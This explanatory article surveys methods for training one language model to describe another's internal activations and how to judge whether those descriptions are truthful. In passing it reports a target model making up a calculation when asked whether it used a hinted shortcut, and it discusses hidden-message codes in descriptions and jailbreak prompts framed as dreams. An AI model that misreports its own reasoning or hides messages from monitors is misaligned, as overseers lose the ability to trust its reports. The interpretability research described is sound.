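# When a learned translator of a neural network's activations is truthful

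## How a model is trained to describe another model's activations

Activation verbalization is a family of methods in interpretability, the study of what goes on inside trained neural networks. One language model, the verbalizer, receives numbers copied from inside another, the target model, and describes them in ordinary language. People can't read these numbers directly, and a model's visible output can omit things that its internal state contains, so a working translator would help anyone checking a model for safety. Anthropic's *Natural Language Autoencoders* (2026) describes how the company used such a translator in pre-release audits of two of its models, Claude Opus 4.6 and Claude Mythos Preview.

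A verbalizer's description of activations can be wrong, and there is usually no independent English account of what the activations encode to check it against. What counts as a true description is therefore an open question, partly about definitions and partly about evidence, and the answer depends a good deal on how the verbalizer learned to write its descriptions.

### Layers, token positions, activations and probes

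A language model splits text into tokens, which are words or pieces of words, and converts each token into an embedding, a vector (list of numbers) of fixed length. The vectors then pass through a stack of layers, several dozen in most models. In each layer, an attention module moves information between token positions, and a multi-layer perceptron transforms the vector at each position separately. Both modules add their results to the existing vector. This running total is called the residual stream, and *Understanding AI from the Inside* (Barez, Wu and colleagues, 2026), a survey of the field, describes it as a shared channel that every component reads from and writes to. After the last layer, the model turns the final vector into a probability for each possible next token.

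An activation is the vector in the residual stream at one layer and one token position. In a mid-sized model it contains several thousand numbers. A ten-token prompt in a model with 36 layers produces 360 of these vectors, and a description usually covers one of them or a short run. A description that is true of one activation may be false of the activation a layer earlier.

Long before verbalizers, the standard way to read an activation was a probe, a small classifier that predicts one property from the vector. To build a probe for sentiment, a researcher runs many film reviews through the model, records the activation at the same layer for each, and labels each review as positive or negative. A fitting procedure then finds weights W and a constant b such that g(Wh + b) gives the right label for each activation h, where g is a fixed function that turns the raw score into a prediction. If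 the probe also labels new reviews correctly, sentiment is decodable from that layer.

A probe's result supports only limited conclusions, as Barez and colleagues stress. Later layers may never use the property the probe detects. The probe may have picked up something that merely correlates with the property, and a probe that fails may have been too weak to find it. Still, a probe's output has one fixed meaning, and anyone with labelled examples can count its errors, though somebody must first choose the property and collect the labels. Anthropic presents its verbalizers as probes "on demand", for which the researcher only has to write the question in words. However, a verbalizer's output has no fixed meaning, and its errors are harder to count.

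### From a vector to a sentence

The basic procedure has changed little since 2024. A researcher runs the target model on some text and copies the activation at a chosen layer and position. The researcher then writes the verbalizer a prompt containing a placeholder token and a question or instruction about it. As the verbalizer processes this prompt, the software replaces the placeholder's vector with the copied activation, either at the embedding or after one of the first few layers. The remaining layers process the activation as they would a word's vector, and the verbalizer generates its answer one token at a time, as usual.

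Each word the verbalizer produces depends on the inserted vector, the wording of the prompt, the words already generated and everything the verbalizer learned in its own training. Most problems with these methods arise because these influences are hard to tell apart.

The verbalizer is usually a copy of the target model, since a copy already uses the same internal coordinates, but a different model can be used. In some experiments in *Faithful Activation Verbalization* (2026), Qwen3-0.6B, a very small model, describes activations from much larger models made by other companies. The paper divides existing verbalizers into those that need no training and those that do. Those that need no training mostly came first.

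### Untrained patching

Two groups published general versions early in 2024, and neither trained the verbalizer. *Patchscopes* (Ghandeharioun, Caciularu and colleagues, 2024) uses prompts that set up a pattern for the model to continue. One prompt lists pairs of identical words (cat → cat, 135 → 135, hello → hello) and ends with a question mark. The method inserts the activation at the question mark, and a model that continues the pattern will output the word the activation stands for.

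For longer descriptions, they used a list of names, each followed by a short explanation. They took the activation at the last token of "Diana, Princess of Wales" from the early layers of Vicuna 13B, an open chat model. The verbalizer described a country in the United Kingdom from layers 1 and 2, a country in Europe from layer 3, a title held by queens from layer 4, and the title of the wife of the Prince of Wales from layer 5. The description from layer 6 was the first to identify Diana herself, and it included her dates, her marriage and her humanitarian work. This suggests that the model gathers the earlier words of the name into the last token step by step. A probe would not have found this, because nobody would have thought to include those intermediate answers in its list of labels.

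The layer-6 vector may not have contained the dates. Ghandeharioun and colleagues warn that the computation after the insertion can add information. A model that identifies Diana from the vector can supply the years of her life from what it learned in training. The method shows that the rest of the network can produce this text from this vector, but the text may well contain more information than the vector does.

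They also compared patching with linear probes on twelve tasks that involved recovering a fact about a named thing, such as a company's chief executive or a country's currency. Patching did clearly better on six and clearly worse on one. The comparison somewhat favored patching, because its answer counted as correct if it appeared anywhere in twenty tokens of text, at any of the insertion layers tried, while the probe's single prediction had to be right. Half of the tasks also had fewer than forty examples for training and testing the probe.

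Chen, Vondrick and Mao (2024), in *SelfIE*, built on the fact that a chat model can repeat or summarise a message on request. Their prompt has a placeholder where the message should be, followed by an instruction such as "Please repeat the previous message". They noticed that the verbalizer tends to continue sentences. If it renders a vector as "Mount Everest is a popular tourist attraction", the output does not show whether the vector encodes the whole sentence or only "Mount Everest", with the verbalizer adding the rest.

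Their remedy was to give each word a relevancy score, which is the word's probability with the activation minus its probability given the same prompt and preceding words without the activation. A word with a score near zero was about as likely without the activation. The score is a sensible filter for padding, but a high score shows only that the word depends on the activation. A verbalizer that systematically misread an activation would produce false words that also depend on it.

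According to Barez and colleagues, the main weakness of both methods is that the model has not been trained on vectors inserted this way. Inserting one pushes the model's internal state outside the range its training covered, so the text it produces can distort or lose the information in the vector.

### LatentQA

The obvious response is to train the verbalizer to describe activations. *LatentQA* (Pan, Chen and Steinhardt, 2024) treats this task as question answering. The training needs correct answers, which nobody can look up in the vector, so the researchers put the relevant information in the target model's prompts. One prompt instructs the model to convey "a brief sense of triumphant hubris" in its next reply. The researchers record the resulting activations and pair them with a question and answer about how the assistant writes its replies. The answer mentions a sense of self-assured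 victory. Another language model wrote both the prompts and the question-answer pairs. The researchers then fine-tune the verbalizer, which means training it further on this narrower task, until it gives the correct answers from the activations alone.

The approach assumes that a fact in the prompt is also in the activation, because the target answers describe the text rather than the activation. If the activation has lost the fact, or never held it in usable form, the training example rewards the translator for a lucky guess.

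Methods also differ in how many activation vectors they give the verbalizer. Li, Ceballos Arroyo and colleagues (2025), in *Do Activation Verbalization Methods Convey Privileged Information?*, point out that Patchscopes and SelfIE insert the vector from a single token, whereas LatentQA inserts those from every token position at the chosen layer. A verbalizer that receives all of these vectors may be able to reconstruct the original text (text inversion) and answer from that, as any reader of the text could.

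### Activation oracles

Karvonen, Chua and colleagues (2025), in *Activation Oracles*, kept the question-and-answer format and made the training much broader. An activation oracle receives a prompt that gives the layer number, then one placeholder for each inserted vector, then a free question, for example whether the sentiment is positive. The activation v enters after the oracle's second layer, by addition:

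h′ = h + ‖h‖ · v / ‖v‖

Here h is the oracle's own state at the placeholder, h′ is the state that replaces it, and double bars denote a vector's length. The formula keeps the direction of v but rescales it to the length of h, so that activations from different layers have comparable lengths. The researchers first tried replacing h outright, as LatentQA does, but during training the states at the placeholder positions grew by a factor of up to 100,000.

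The training set has about a million examples of three sorts:

- 64,000 come from the LatentQA data, in which a system prompt (standing instructions to the assistant) prescribes a personality, such as talking like a pirate, and the questions concern the assistant's manner.
- 336,000 are yes/no questions that the researchers made from seven existing classification datasets, on matters such as sentiment, verb tense and whether a statement is true.
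- 600,000 ask the oracle to predict the words that came before or after the activation in ordinary web text and chat logs.

Context prediction needs no labels because the answers come from the text itself, so training examples can be made from any amount of text. Karvonen and colleagues compared oracles trained on 400,000 examples each, and the one with 60% context prediction examples did better on most measures than the one trained only on the other two kinds. Fine-tuning a model of eight billion parameters takes about ten hours on a single high-end processor.

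One test used models trained to play a version of the game Taboo, in which the model gives hints about a secret word but never says it. The researchers took activations from such a model on a prompt that did not contain the word, and asked the oracle what the word was. It was right 21% of the time, against 4% for the best earlier method that uses the model's internals. The oracle's training had included no activations from models with a secret, so this is good evidence that an oracle can sometimes report more than the input text. But about four in five answers were wrong, and the wrong answers looked like the right ones. Karvonen and colleagues acknowledge that the oracle often guesses, because its training never taught it to express doubt.

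In *Building Better Activation Oracles*, Bauer, De Schamphelaere and colleagues (2026) traced part of the problem to the LatentQA data. They concluded that many of its questions concern details of the prompt that are hard to recover from the activations, which encourages an oracle to guess or stay vague. They created new questions from the target model's written reasoning. A separate model splits the reasoning in two and writes a question about the second part that would be hard to answer from the text of the first part but might be answerable from that part's activations. This change alone raised the oracle's score on their test suite from 0.244 to 0.310, where 0 is chance. With activations from five adjacent layers, training text generated by the target model, and a stronger injection, the score reached 0.435. Bauer and colleagues call the gains in capability marginal and report that the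 improved oracles still hallucinate frequently.

*Natural Language Autoencoders Produce Unsupervised Explanations of LLM Activations* (Fraser-Taliente, Kantamneni et al., 2026) introduced natural language autoencoders (NLAs), which are trained without known correct descriptions. The verbalizer writes a free-form description of an activation, and a second model, the reconstructor, tries to predict the original activation from that text. Training rewards both models when the prediction is close.

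### Three kinds of claim

In one example of this last method, Fraser-Taliente and colleagues gave Claude Opus 4.6 the first line of a rhyming couplet, "He saw a carrot and had to grab it", which the model completes with "His hunger was like a starving rabbit". An NLA then described the activation at the line break, before the model had written the second line. The description opens with "Limerick/poem structure with humorous punchline pattern", suggests endings such as "Because he was a greedy rabbit", and presents "Wearing my white jacket, painting in the summer" as a quotation from the text.

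The mention of a white jacket is a claim about the input text. Anyone can check it by reading the prompt, and it is false because the couplet contains no jacket. Claims about the input are the only kind that can all be checked against a known answer, so most counts of verbalizer errors measure these.

The claim that the activation encodes a coming rhyme on "rabbit" is about the model's internal state, and the prompt cannot settle it because the word has not yet appeared. If researchers changed the first line so that "rabbit" no longer rhymed, and the description still mentioned rabbits, that would count against the claim. It would suggest that the verbalizer was associating carrots with rabbits by itself. It would also count against the claim if a probe trained on many couplets could not predict the coming rhyme at the line break, although a failed probe is weak evidence for the reasons given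 above.

A claim about a model's internal state can be false even when the matching claim about the world is true. Anthropic gives the example of a target model that represents several facts about a user without inferring from them that the user is Irish. An oracle trained to report on users might make that inference itself, and "the user is Irish" would then be true of the user but false as a description of the model's state. An oracle can also fail to report a concept that is present. *When Activation Oracles Learn Not to Read* (2026) distinguishes between a concept's presence in an activation and the oracle's ability to put it into words, so a description that omits a concept is poor evidence that the activation lacks it.

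The final claim is that the rabbit plan causes the rabbit ending. Testing this requires changing the activation. Fraser-Taliente and colleagues rewrote the description to be about a mouse, a house and cheese, used the reconstructor to turn the old and new texts into vectors, and added the difference between them to the model's activation at the line break. With a strong enough push, "mouse" and "house" became the most common endings, though the intervention worked only about half the time. If the rhyme had never changed, that would have counted against the claim without refuting it, because the model might hold the same plan in more than one place. Verbalizers' descriptions seldom state effects. They usually name a content, and the reader infers that it affects the output. That inference needs its own evidence, because an activation can also carry what Barez and colleagues call "leftover"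 information, which later layers never use.

### Truth, fluency, usefulness and honesty

Fluency is no guide to any of this. A language model writes smooth sentences whatever vector it receives, as the Mount Everest example shows.

Usefulness is closer to truth but still distinct from it. An early version of Claude Opus 4.6 sometimes answered English questions in Russian or other languages. NLA descriptions suggested that the model was fixated on the idea that the user was not a native English speaker, which led Anthropic's researchers to training data in which the question had been translated into English but the answer had not. The descriptions helped in that investigation, but the same researchers advise reading them for themes because the specific details are often invented. A description can also be true but useless, as "this is some text" would be in answer to any question. *Confidence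 and Calibration of Activation Oracles* (2026) cites an earlier test in which about half of the oracles' free-text answers were too generic for anyone to check.

Honesty depends on whether speakers believe what they assert. Calling a verbalizer dishonest assumes that it believes one thing about the activation and writes another, and nothing in the methods above requires that assumption. Training on questions with answers rewards an answer every time, so the model will produce one even when the vector contains little relevant information. The result is confabulation, a specific statement that its source does not support. A verbalizer can therefore be wrong most of the time without either it or the target model intending to deceive.

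There are five main proposals for what a truthful description must do. Under the reconstruction criterion, a description is better the more accurately the activation can be rebuilt from its text. Under the prediction criterion, a reader of the description should be able to predict what the target model will do, including on inputs not yet tried. The intervention criterion requires that changing the thing described changes the model's behavior as the description implies. The calibration criterion requires that about 80% of the statements a verbalizer makes with 80% confidence are true. Under the information criterion, a description is truthful to the degree that it reduces a reader's uncertainty about the activation or some property of the model.

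## The view that a good description lets the activation be rebuilt

Nobody can look up what an activation encodes, so Anthropic checks an NLA's descriptions indirectly. It counts a description as good if the reconstructor's prediction from it is close to the original activation. The researchers already have that activation, so the test needs no labels or human judge.

The argument for the test is that the reconstructor never receives the activation or the text that the target model was processing. Without a description, it could do no better than guess the average activation every time, so any improvement on that must come from the words. Words that allow a partial recovery must therefore carry part of what the activation encodes, and words that allow an exact recovery must carry all of it.

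Fraser-Taliente and colleagues see a further advantage in reconstruction training over activation oracles, because it works on any activation, including one whose contents nobody has guessed. An oracle is trained on examples with known answers and has to generalize from them to the questions that matter in an audit.

Natural language autoencoders (NLAs) are named after the autoencoder, a network that learns to convert its input into a restricted code and then reproduce the input from that code. *Natural Language Autoencoders Identify Without Explaining* (Šekrst and Geld, 2026) compares NLAs with sparse autoencoders, an established interpretability tool. A sparse autoencoder represents each activation as a weighted sum of a few directions, called features, from a large learned dictionary. Someone then has to work out what each feature stands for, typically by looking at the texts in which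 it is most active. An NLA doesn't require this step because its code is in English.

### The objective and the score

Let h be an activation, z the description that the verbalizer writes, and R(z) the vector that the reconstructor predicts from it. Training minimizes the average squared distance between the original and the prediction:

L = E ‖h − R(z)‖²

The average E runs over activations from a large body of text and over the descriptions that the verbalizer produces for them. Researchers report the result as the fraction of variance explained (FVE):

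FVE = 1 − L / E ‖h − h̄‖²

Here h̄ is the mean activation, and the denominator is the average squared error from always predicting h̄. If that error were 0.8 and the error of the reconstructor using descriptions were 0.2, the FVE would be 0.75.

Fraser-Taliente and colleagues first scale every activation to length 1, so only its direction counts. When the prediction also has length 1, the squared distance between the two vectors is 2(1 − cos θ), where θ is the angle between them. *Verbalizing Activation Differences with Natural Language Autoencoders* (2026) gives the training reward in this form. A squared distance of 0.2 corresponds to an angle of about 26 degrees.

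FVE is an average, which limits what we can infer from it. In a mixture of chat logs and web pages, a description that only identifies the kind of text explains some of the variance. A score of 0.75 leaves a quarter of the variance unexplained. That quarter could be noise, or it could include the one fact an auditor needs, because a fact that seldom matters to the model may contribute very little to the variance.

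A description can also become more informative without earning a higher reward, as *Understanding Confabulation and Rethinking Reconstruction in Activation Explanations* (Lek, Xia and colleagues, 2026) proves with an artificial example. Many different activations could have produced the same description z, and the best prediction depends only on their average, μ(z). The lowest expected error is 2 − 2‖μ(z)‖. In the example, there are four equally likely activations, pointing up, down, left and right. A description that rules out up and down is true and informative, but left and right average to zero, so the lowest expected error stays at 2, the same as with no description.

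### What each part of the training prevents

The verbalizer and the reconstructor both begin as copies of the target. The verbalizer receives the activation, multiplied by a large constant, in place of a placeholder's embedding, and writes four or five short passages, under 500 tokens in all. The reconstructor stops at the layer the activation came from. It processes the description inside a fixed prompt, and a learned affine map (multiplication by a matrix, then addition of a constant vector) turns its state at the last token into a prediction of the activation. Šekrst and Geld explain that the map is necessary because a model's state after processing a description lies in a different region from its state after processing the original text.

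Plain copies do not train well. The verbalizer has never received a vector from the middle of the network in place of a word's embedding, so it produces nonsense. In some early runs, the descriptions degenerated into garbled text while the FVE went up, because the two models were passing information through text that no person could use.

Fraser-Taliente and colleagues therefore added a warm start, a round of ordinary supervised training before the reconstruction training. They gave Claude Opus 4.5 snippets of text that broke off at a random point, and asked it for the features that a language model would most need to predict what comes next. One snippet, about arrests at the Korean court in 1519, ends mid-name at "Annals of the Jos". Opus 4.5's summary mentions the formal style of a historical chronicle and the need to complete the word "Joseon". The researchers then trained the verbalizer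 to write each summary from the activation at the break, and the reconstructor to predict the activation from the summary. This produces readable descriptions and an FVE of about 0.3 to 0.4.

Opus 4.5 had no access to the activations, so in its summaries it was guessing from the text what another model would be computing. Fraser-Taliente and colleagues acknowledge that the prompt "leads the witness" and that the summaries introduce unknown biases. The style of the summaries, short paragraphs with topic headings, persists through all the later training.

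Zhang and Turner (2026), in *How robust are natural language autoencoders*, tested whether arbitrary content survives too. They added the sentence "Furthermore, I think that Carthage must be destroyed" to every warm-start summary for a small open model, and the verbalizer learned to end every description with it. Reconstruction training removed the sentence from all descriptions in fewer than 100 iterations, about an eighth of the run. The sentence was the same for every activation, so it used up space without helping the reconstructor. This is good evidence that the objective removes content unrelated to the activation. It seems much less effective at removing false content that is related to the text, since an NLA that started from deliberately false summaries still reached an FVE of 0.68, against 0.70 after a normal start.

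After the warm start, training repeats three steps:

1. The researchers draw a batch of activations, and the verbalizer writes a group of descriptions for each.
2. The reconstructor takes one step of ordinary regression, which moves its prediction from each description closer to the true activation.
3. The verbalizer takes one step of reinforcement learning, in which the reward is higher the closer the reconstructor's prediction was. Descriptions that did better than others of the same activation become more likely.

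The two models need different training methods because their outputs differ. The reconstructor outputs a vector, so the training software can calculate how to change each weight to reduce the error. The verbalizer outputs a sequence of separate word choices, and that calculation doesn't work through them, so the software tries several descriptions and reinforces the better ones. In *Evaluating and Improving Natural Language Autoencoders*, Bazzani and Mossing (2026) ran 500 iterations, each using eight descriptions for each of 256 activations. Because the reconstructor keeps learning, it can adapt to changes in how the verbalizer writes, but this would also let the two models settle on wording that only the reconstructor can decode.

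A penalty on the verbalizer counteracts this. The software compares the verbalizer's probabilities for each next word with its probabilities just after the warm start, and lowers the reward in proportion to the difference (the Kullback–Leibler divergence). Strings of odd tokens were very improbable after the warm start, so producing them now lowers the reward. According to Fraser-Taliente and colleagues, the penalty preserves fluency. It does little to prevent false statements, because a false sentence in the starting style can be about as probable as a true one.

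### How well reconstruction works, and what improves with it

The NLAs for Claude Haiku 3.5, Haiku 4.5 and Opus 4.6 reached FVEs of 0.6 to 0.8, each at a layer about two-thirds of the way through the model. FVE grew roughly with the logarithm of the number of training steps, so each further gain of the same size takes more steps than the last. For Gemma-3-27B, an open model from Google, raising FVE from 0.38 to 0.71 took a day and a half on sixteen high-end processors.

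These scores are reproducible. The model card for *nla-qwen2.5-7b-L20-av*, a verbalizer that Fraser-Taliente and colleagues released, lists a score of 0.752 on its training data, and Lek and colleagues got about 0.75 when they repeated the training on three open models. *Verbalizing Activation Differences with Natural Language Autoencoders* also found that an NLA loses little FVE on a lightly fine-tuned version of its target model.

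Besides a high score, the view needs descriptions to become more informative as reconstruction improves. Fraser-Taliente and colleagues checked this with five tasks whose answers they knew. In tests of this kind, another language model answers a question from the description. One task is to classify the source text, and another is to pick its true continuation from a list. Bazzani and Mossing describe a third, in which the target model works through about thirty multiple-choice questions, each with a black square next to one option. The square always marks the right answer in some transcripts and always marks a wrong one in others, and the description should show which.

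Scores rose with training on all five tasks and for all three Claude models. Some gains were small. On classification, the NLA for Opus 4.6 rose from 83% after the warm start to 86%. Fraser-Taliente and colleagues suggest that the activation may lack the remaining information, that the test may be noisy, or that the information may be hard to put into words. They also point out that a language model with the full input text would probably do well on every task. The results therefore show that training improves NLA descriptions, but not that the descriptions contain anything an ordinary reader of the prompt would miss.

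A higher FVE also does not mean that one model's NLA will perform better than another's. The NLA for Opus 4.6 had the lowest FVE of the three throughout training, yet it did best on four of the five tasks.

Lek and colleagues provide stronger evidence that training adds specific information. They built pairs of texts that use almost the same words but give different answers to a question, such as "Alice lent Bob a book" and "Bob lent Alice a book". A description that mentions only that a book was lent would not help anyone tell who lent it. They measured how much more probable the correct answer became when the judging model had the description of the right text instead of the description of the other text. After the warm start, the correct answer was about 1.8 to 3 times as probable, depending on the target model. Within a few hundred updates, this rose to between 3.3 and 11 times. The same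 training runs also increased the share of claims that the source text did not support and the number of writing defects.

Bazzani and Mossing found that the link between reconstruction and usefulness weakens with longer training. They tracked NLAs for Qwen3-8B, a small open model, on a new set of tasks. Every score improved sharply in the first 100 iterations, but two then declined while reconstruction kept improving. One of these two tasks was to identify which of three eras a passage of old prose came from. In the other, the target model had to answer a mathematics problem at once, and the researchers checked whether the description of the activation just before the answer named a plausible method of solution. They tentatively suggest that details compete for space in the description, so one that matters to an auditor but contributes little to the vector is replaced by one that contributes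 more.

If this is right, reconstruction is a good guide early in training and a poor one later, and nobody could tell from the FVE alone when the change occurs.

Fraser-Taliente and colleagues also compared the descriptions with sparse autoencoder features active in the same activations, and generally found strong agreement. The comparison has some value because the features come from a separate method, but it is a loose check. Features tend to stand for broad concepts while NLA claims are often specific, so a feature for Korean history would support even a description that names the wrong king.

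If reconstruction training teaches a verbalizer to read activations in general, the verbalizer should also be a good starting point for an activation oracle. The researchers took versions of the Opus 4.6 verbalizer from different stages of its training and fine-tuned each on LatentQA's questions and answers. All of them did better than a model with no earlier training on activations. But more reconstruction training did not reliably help, and the warm-start version sometimes beat the later ones. Models trained only on the simpler task of reproducing the words before an activation often did just as well. Much of the skill may therefore come from any sustained training in turning activations into text.

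### Chalnev's cycle-consistent oracles

Fraser-Taliente and colleagues credit Slava Chalnev with independently developing almost the same method, under the name cycle-consistent activation oracles. Chalnev compares the idea to translating a sentence into another language and back, which should give something close to the original. Chalnev also warm-started the verbalizer, but on LatentQA-style questions and the prediction of nearby words rather than on another model's summaries, and then trained it by reinforcement learning with a reconstructor and a fluency penalty.

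Chalnev read the results more skeptically than Anthropic did. For a word problem in which Alice gives apples to Bob, the verbalizer described Sarah giving away marbles. It correctly described a female character giving away a number of objects, but got every detail wrong. Yet the descriptions were distinctive enough that the reconstructed vectors identified the right activation from a pool of 1,000 about 96% of the time. Chalnev concluded that the descriptions were mostly guesses about the surrounding text, and that the reward encouraged such guesses. Linear probes also beat the descriptions on all six classification tasks. The experiment used a small model and descriptions of at most 128 tokens, so its error rate is weak evidence about larger NLAs. The experiment does show that descriptions can identify activations with high accuracy while getting the names and objects wrong.

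### The case for descriptions that nobody asked for

An NLA receives the same general instruction every time, not a specific question. Fraser-Taliente and colleagues prefer its descriptions to an oracle's answers partly because auditors often don't know what to ask. When Opus 4.6 unexpectedly replied in Russian, for example, the descriptions referred to Russian long before the reply began, and the researchers doubt they would have thought of a question that revealed this.

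Their other reason is that an unprompted mention can be stronger evidence than an answer to a direct question. An oracle asked "Does the model represent the user as Russian?" can produce a plausible yes from the question alone, but a mention of Russian in an unprompted description cannot have come from the question. The strength of the evidence is how often the mention occurs when the activation encodes the idea, divided by how often it occurs when the activation does not. To use invented numbers, suppose an oracle answers yes for 90% of activations that encode the idea and 45% of those that don't. Its yes multiplies the odds that the idea is encoded by 2. If an unprompted verbalizer mentions Russian for 30% and 1% of the same two groups, a mention multiplies the odds by 30. The drawback is that this verbalizer would miss the idea 70% of the time, so a description that didn't mention Russian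 would be only weak evidence that the idea was absent.

The researchers partly checked how often such mentions occur by chance. They examined five transcripts in which the model switched to Russian, Chinese, Korean, Arabic or Spanish. In each, the descriptions referred to the language the model would switch to well before the switch, while references to other foreign languages stayed near zero. This rules out the possibility that the verbalizer names languages at random, but it could still be finding faint hints about the user in the activation and drawing its own conclusion from them.

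Experience with oracles supports the worry about leading questions. When Fraser-Taliente and colleagues slightly reworded the questions to their oracles, scores changed by up to ten percentage points in either direction. When asked about a reply on bypassing electronic locks, one oracle gave a made-up rationale about making brand names memorable. The researchers found such fabrications harder to spot than an NLA's, because an oracle's fabrication can fit the question.

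Unprompted descriptions are still subject to suggestion. The verbalizer learned from the summaries what kinds of things descriptions contain, and the activation's general topic can prompt associations just as a question can. An auditor who reads hundreds of descriptions and remembers the striking ones also adds a bias that no training method removes. Even so, the argument establishes that an unexpected, repeated mention deserves more weight than a yes to a leading question.

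### What the objective does not require

Fraser-Taliente and colleagues state that nothing in the objective requires a description to be readable or to have any meaningful relation to what the activation contains. They name two degenerate solutions, in which the pair scores well without describing anything.

One possibility is that the description is an unreadable code, as in the garbled early runs, or a readable text with a message hidden in its wording. To look for hidden messages, the researchers paraphrased finished descriptions, shuffled their bullet points or translated them into French, then measured the FVE again. These changes should preserve the meaning but break a code that depends on exact words or their order. The FVE fell only slightly each time, and the drop did not grow over training.

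Two other alterations, shortening a description to two or three sentences and rewriting it to be coherent, lowered the FVE substantially. The researchers expected this because both remove information, and they do not count it as clear evidence of a code. But the coherence rewrite made descriptions coherent partly by removing claims that contradicted each other. Contradictory claims can't all be true, so if removing them contributed to the drop, some false claims were improving the reconstruction. A paraphrase test would not detect this, because a faithful paraphrase of a false claim is still false.

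The other degenerate solution is for the verbalizer to copy the whole input text. The target model computed the activation from that text, and the reconstructor began as a copy of the target's early and middle layers, so it could in principle repeat the computation and recover the activation. The description would be accurate about the input, but an auditor would learn nothing new from it. Full copying is impossible in these NLAs because the training texts are longer than the 500-token limit on descriptions, though the descriptions do sometimes quote whole sentences.

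Bazzani and Mossing trained a reconstructor on the last twelve tokens of the input instead of a description, and it reached an FVE of 0.64. That is well above the usual level after a warm start and within the range of the finished NLAs for Claude, though the target models differ. They tried this because one of their variants, which received the activations from twelve consecutive positions, quoted 11.2 consecutive tokens from the text on average, against 2.8 for the standard version. That variant reached an FVE of about 0.8 and did no worse on most of their tasks, so they do not regard copying as a serious problem at present. Still, an FVE of 0.6 or 0.7 is compatible with a text that contains no interpretation of the model's state.

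Šekrst and Geld argue that the difficulty would remain even if neither degenerate solution occurred. A description only has to identify an activation to let it be rebuilt, as "the Lone Star State" identifies Texas without explaining why a model is processing Texas at that moment. They imagine a description stating that the state responds to apologetic words such as "sorry" and that the model is choosing to break bad news gently. If the mention of apologetic words is enough for the reconstructor, the remark about bad news could be removed, or replaced with a false account of the state's purpose, with little or no change in the score. If the remark does affect the reconstruction, the reward depends on where it moves the predicted vector, so a false account that moves the vector to the same place gets the same reward.

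This objection is strongest against claims about what an activation does. It is weaker against claims about what the activation encodes, where identifying the content is most of the task. If a reconstructor recovers "Texas" from the text, that confirms something an auditor may want to know. But auditors of a model that might be deceptive mostly want to know about purposes, and reconstruction tests claims about purpose least.

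## The view that a good description predicts the model's behavior

Auditors care about a model's purposes largely because those purposes affect what the model will do. The prediction criterion directly tests whether a description helps a reader predict the model's output on other inputs.

Researchers call this property counterfactual simulatability. Simulating a model means predicting its output, and a counterfactual is an altered version of the original input. In *Do Models Explain Themselves?*, Chen, Zhong and colleagues (2023) applied the idea to the explanations that language models write for their own answers. Suppose a model answers that eagles can fly and explains that all birds can fly. A reader would expect it to answer that penguins can fly too. If it answers that they can't, the explanation has misled the reader about the model.

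GPT-4, for example, answered that a bacon sandwich is hard to get in Casablanca because people in Morocco seldom eat pork. But when asked whether pork belly is hard to find there, it answered no. Its explanation was factually sound but a poor guide to how it answers questions about pork.

To measure this, Chen and colleagues had language models write variants of each question that the explanation seemed to settle. Human readers inferred an answer to each variant where they could, and the researchers dropped the variants that the explanation left open. Precision is the share of the remaining set C on which the reader's inference h(x′) matches the model's real answer M(x′):

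precision = (1/|C|) Σ 1[h(x′) = M(x′)]

On yes/no questions, precision averaged about 80%. It had almost no correlation (about 0.02) with how plausible people found the explanations, although the raters agreed with one another moderately well.

The test has to use altered inputs because an explanation often reveals the output it explains. A description that mentions a coming rhyme on "rabbit" makes "rabbit" easy to predict, but it is less helpful for predicting what the model would write if the first line didn't mention a carrot.

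### Behavior instead of vectors

Reconstruction error depends on the size of a mismatch but not its direction, while later layers may respond strongly to some directions and hardly at all to others. A reconstruction that closely matches the original vector may therefore not produce the same output.

Im, Oldfield and colleagues (2026), in *Interpreting Model Reasoning through Behavioral Counterfactuals*, compared the two goals using learned edits to activations instead of text. They gave a model two versions of a prompt about a personal dispute, one of which suggested that the author was in the wrong. They trained a small network to edit the activations under one version so that the model would act as it does under the other. The training target was either the other version's activations or its next-token probabilities. For a small DeepSeek model, matching probabilities closed 47.8% of the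 gap in predictions, while matching activations closed only 20.4%. For a small Gemma model, matching activations left the predictions further off than no edit at all. The experiment involved no descriptions, so it shows only that closeness in activation space doesn't guarantee closeness in behavior.

Behavior also offers an independent check, because neither the verbalizer nor the reconstructor affects how the target model responds to a new prompt. Šekrst and Geld think this kind of independence distinguishes testing an explanation from restating it.

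### The right baseline

A reader who predicts well with a description might have predicted equally well without it. *Not All Explanations Simulate Equally* (2026) tests for this in two phases. The predictor first gets the original input, the model's answer and the altered input, then the same material plus the explanation. The gain between phases is the explanation's uplift. *Do LLM Self-Explanations Help Users Predict Model Behavior?* (2026) uses the same measure, with both people and language models as predictors. Precision alone measures how often explanations mislead readers, but not how much readers learn from them.

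Verbalizers should be judged by how much their descriptions improve a reader's predictions when the reader already has the transcript (the prompt and the model's response). A verbalizer that only copied the prompt would provide no improvement. The test is strict, because a true description of something obvious from the transcript wouldn't count either, but an auditor normally has the transcript anyway.

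### Predictive Concept Decoders

Huang, Choi and colleagues (2025), in *Predictive Concept Decoders*, made prediction the training objective. Their system has two parts, an encoder and a decoder, and its target model is Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct. The encoder compares each activation a with 32,768 learned directions, called concepts, and keeps only the 16 with the highest scores:

a′ = W₂ · TopK(W₁a + b)

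W₁, W₂ and b are learned, and TopK sets all but the highest scores to zero. The decoder, a copy of the target model with some extra trainable weights, receives a′ and a question and writes an answer. Because the encoder runs without the question and the decoder never receives the original activation, the 16 concepts for each token must suffice for any question. A separate procedure gives each concept an English label, which lets a person inspect the concepts the decoder received.

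For the first round of training, the researchers cut passages of web text into three stretches of 16 tokens. The target model processed the first two, the encoder compressed the activations from the second, and the decoder predicted the third. This round needed no human labels, and the main version used 72 million tokens of text. The researchers then froze the encoder and trained the decoder on questions about what the target model assumes about its user, such as the user's marital status.

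The system did about as well as a LatentQA decoder, which receives the full activations, on two user attributes left out of training, gender and age. Huang and colleagues also tried prompts that trick the model into giving instructions for 50 harmful acts. When the prompt presented the instructions as part of a dream, the system's decoder named the harmful act in half of its answers, compared with under 30% for every other method. For a more convoluted trick, removing the 16-concept limit more than tripled the decoder's success rate, so the limit was discarding information that the activations contained. The researchers picked the best of three question wordings for each method and trick, which inflates all of the rates.

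In another test, the target model had to give a specific prime number, such as the 9,950th, and the prompt included the answer as a "top-secret shortcut". When asked whether it had used a shortcut, the model tended to make up a clever calculation, while the decoders' output often mentioned the hint. But any reader of the prompt would also have found the hint, and the researchers compared the decoders only with the model's own account.

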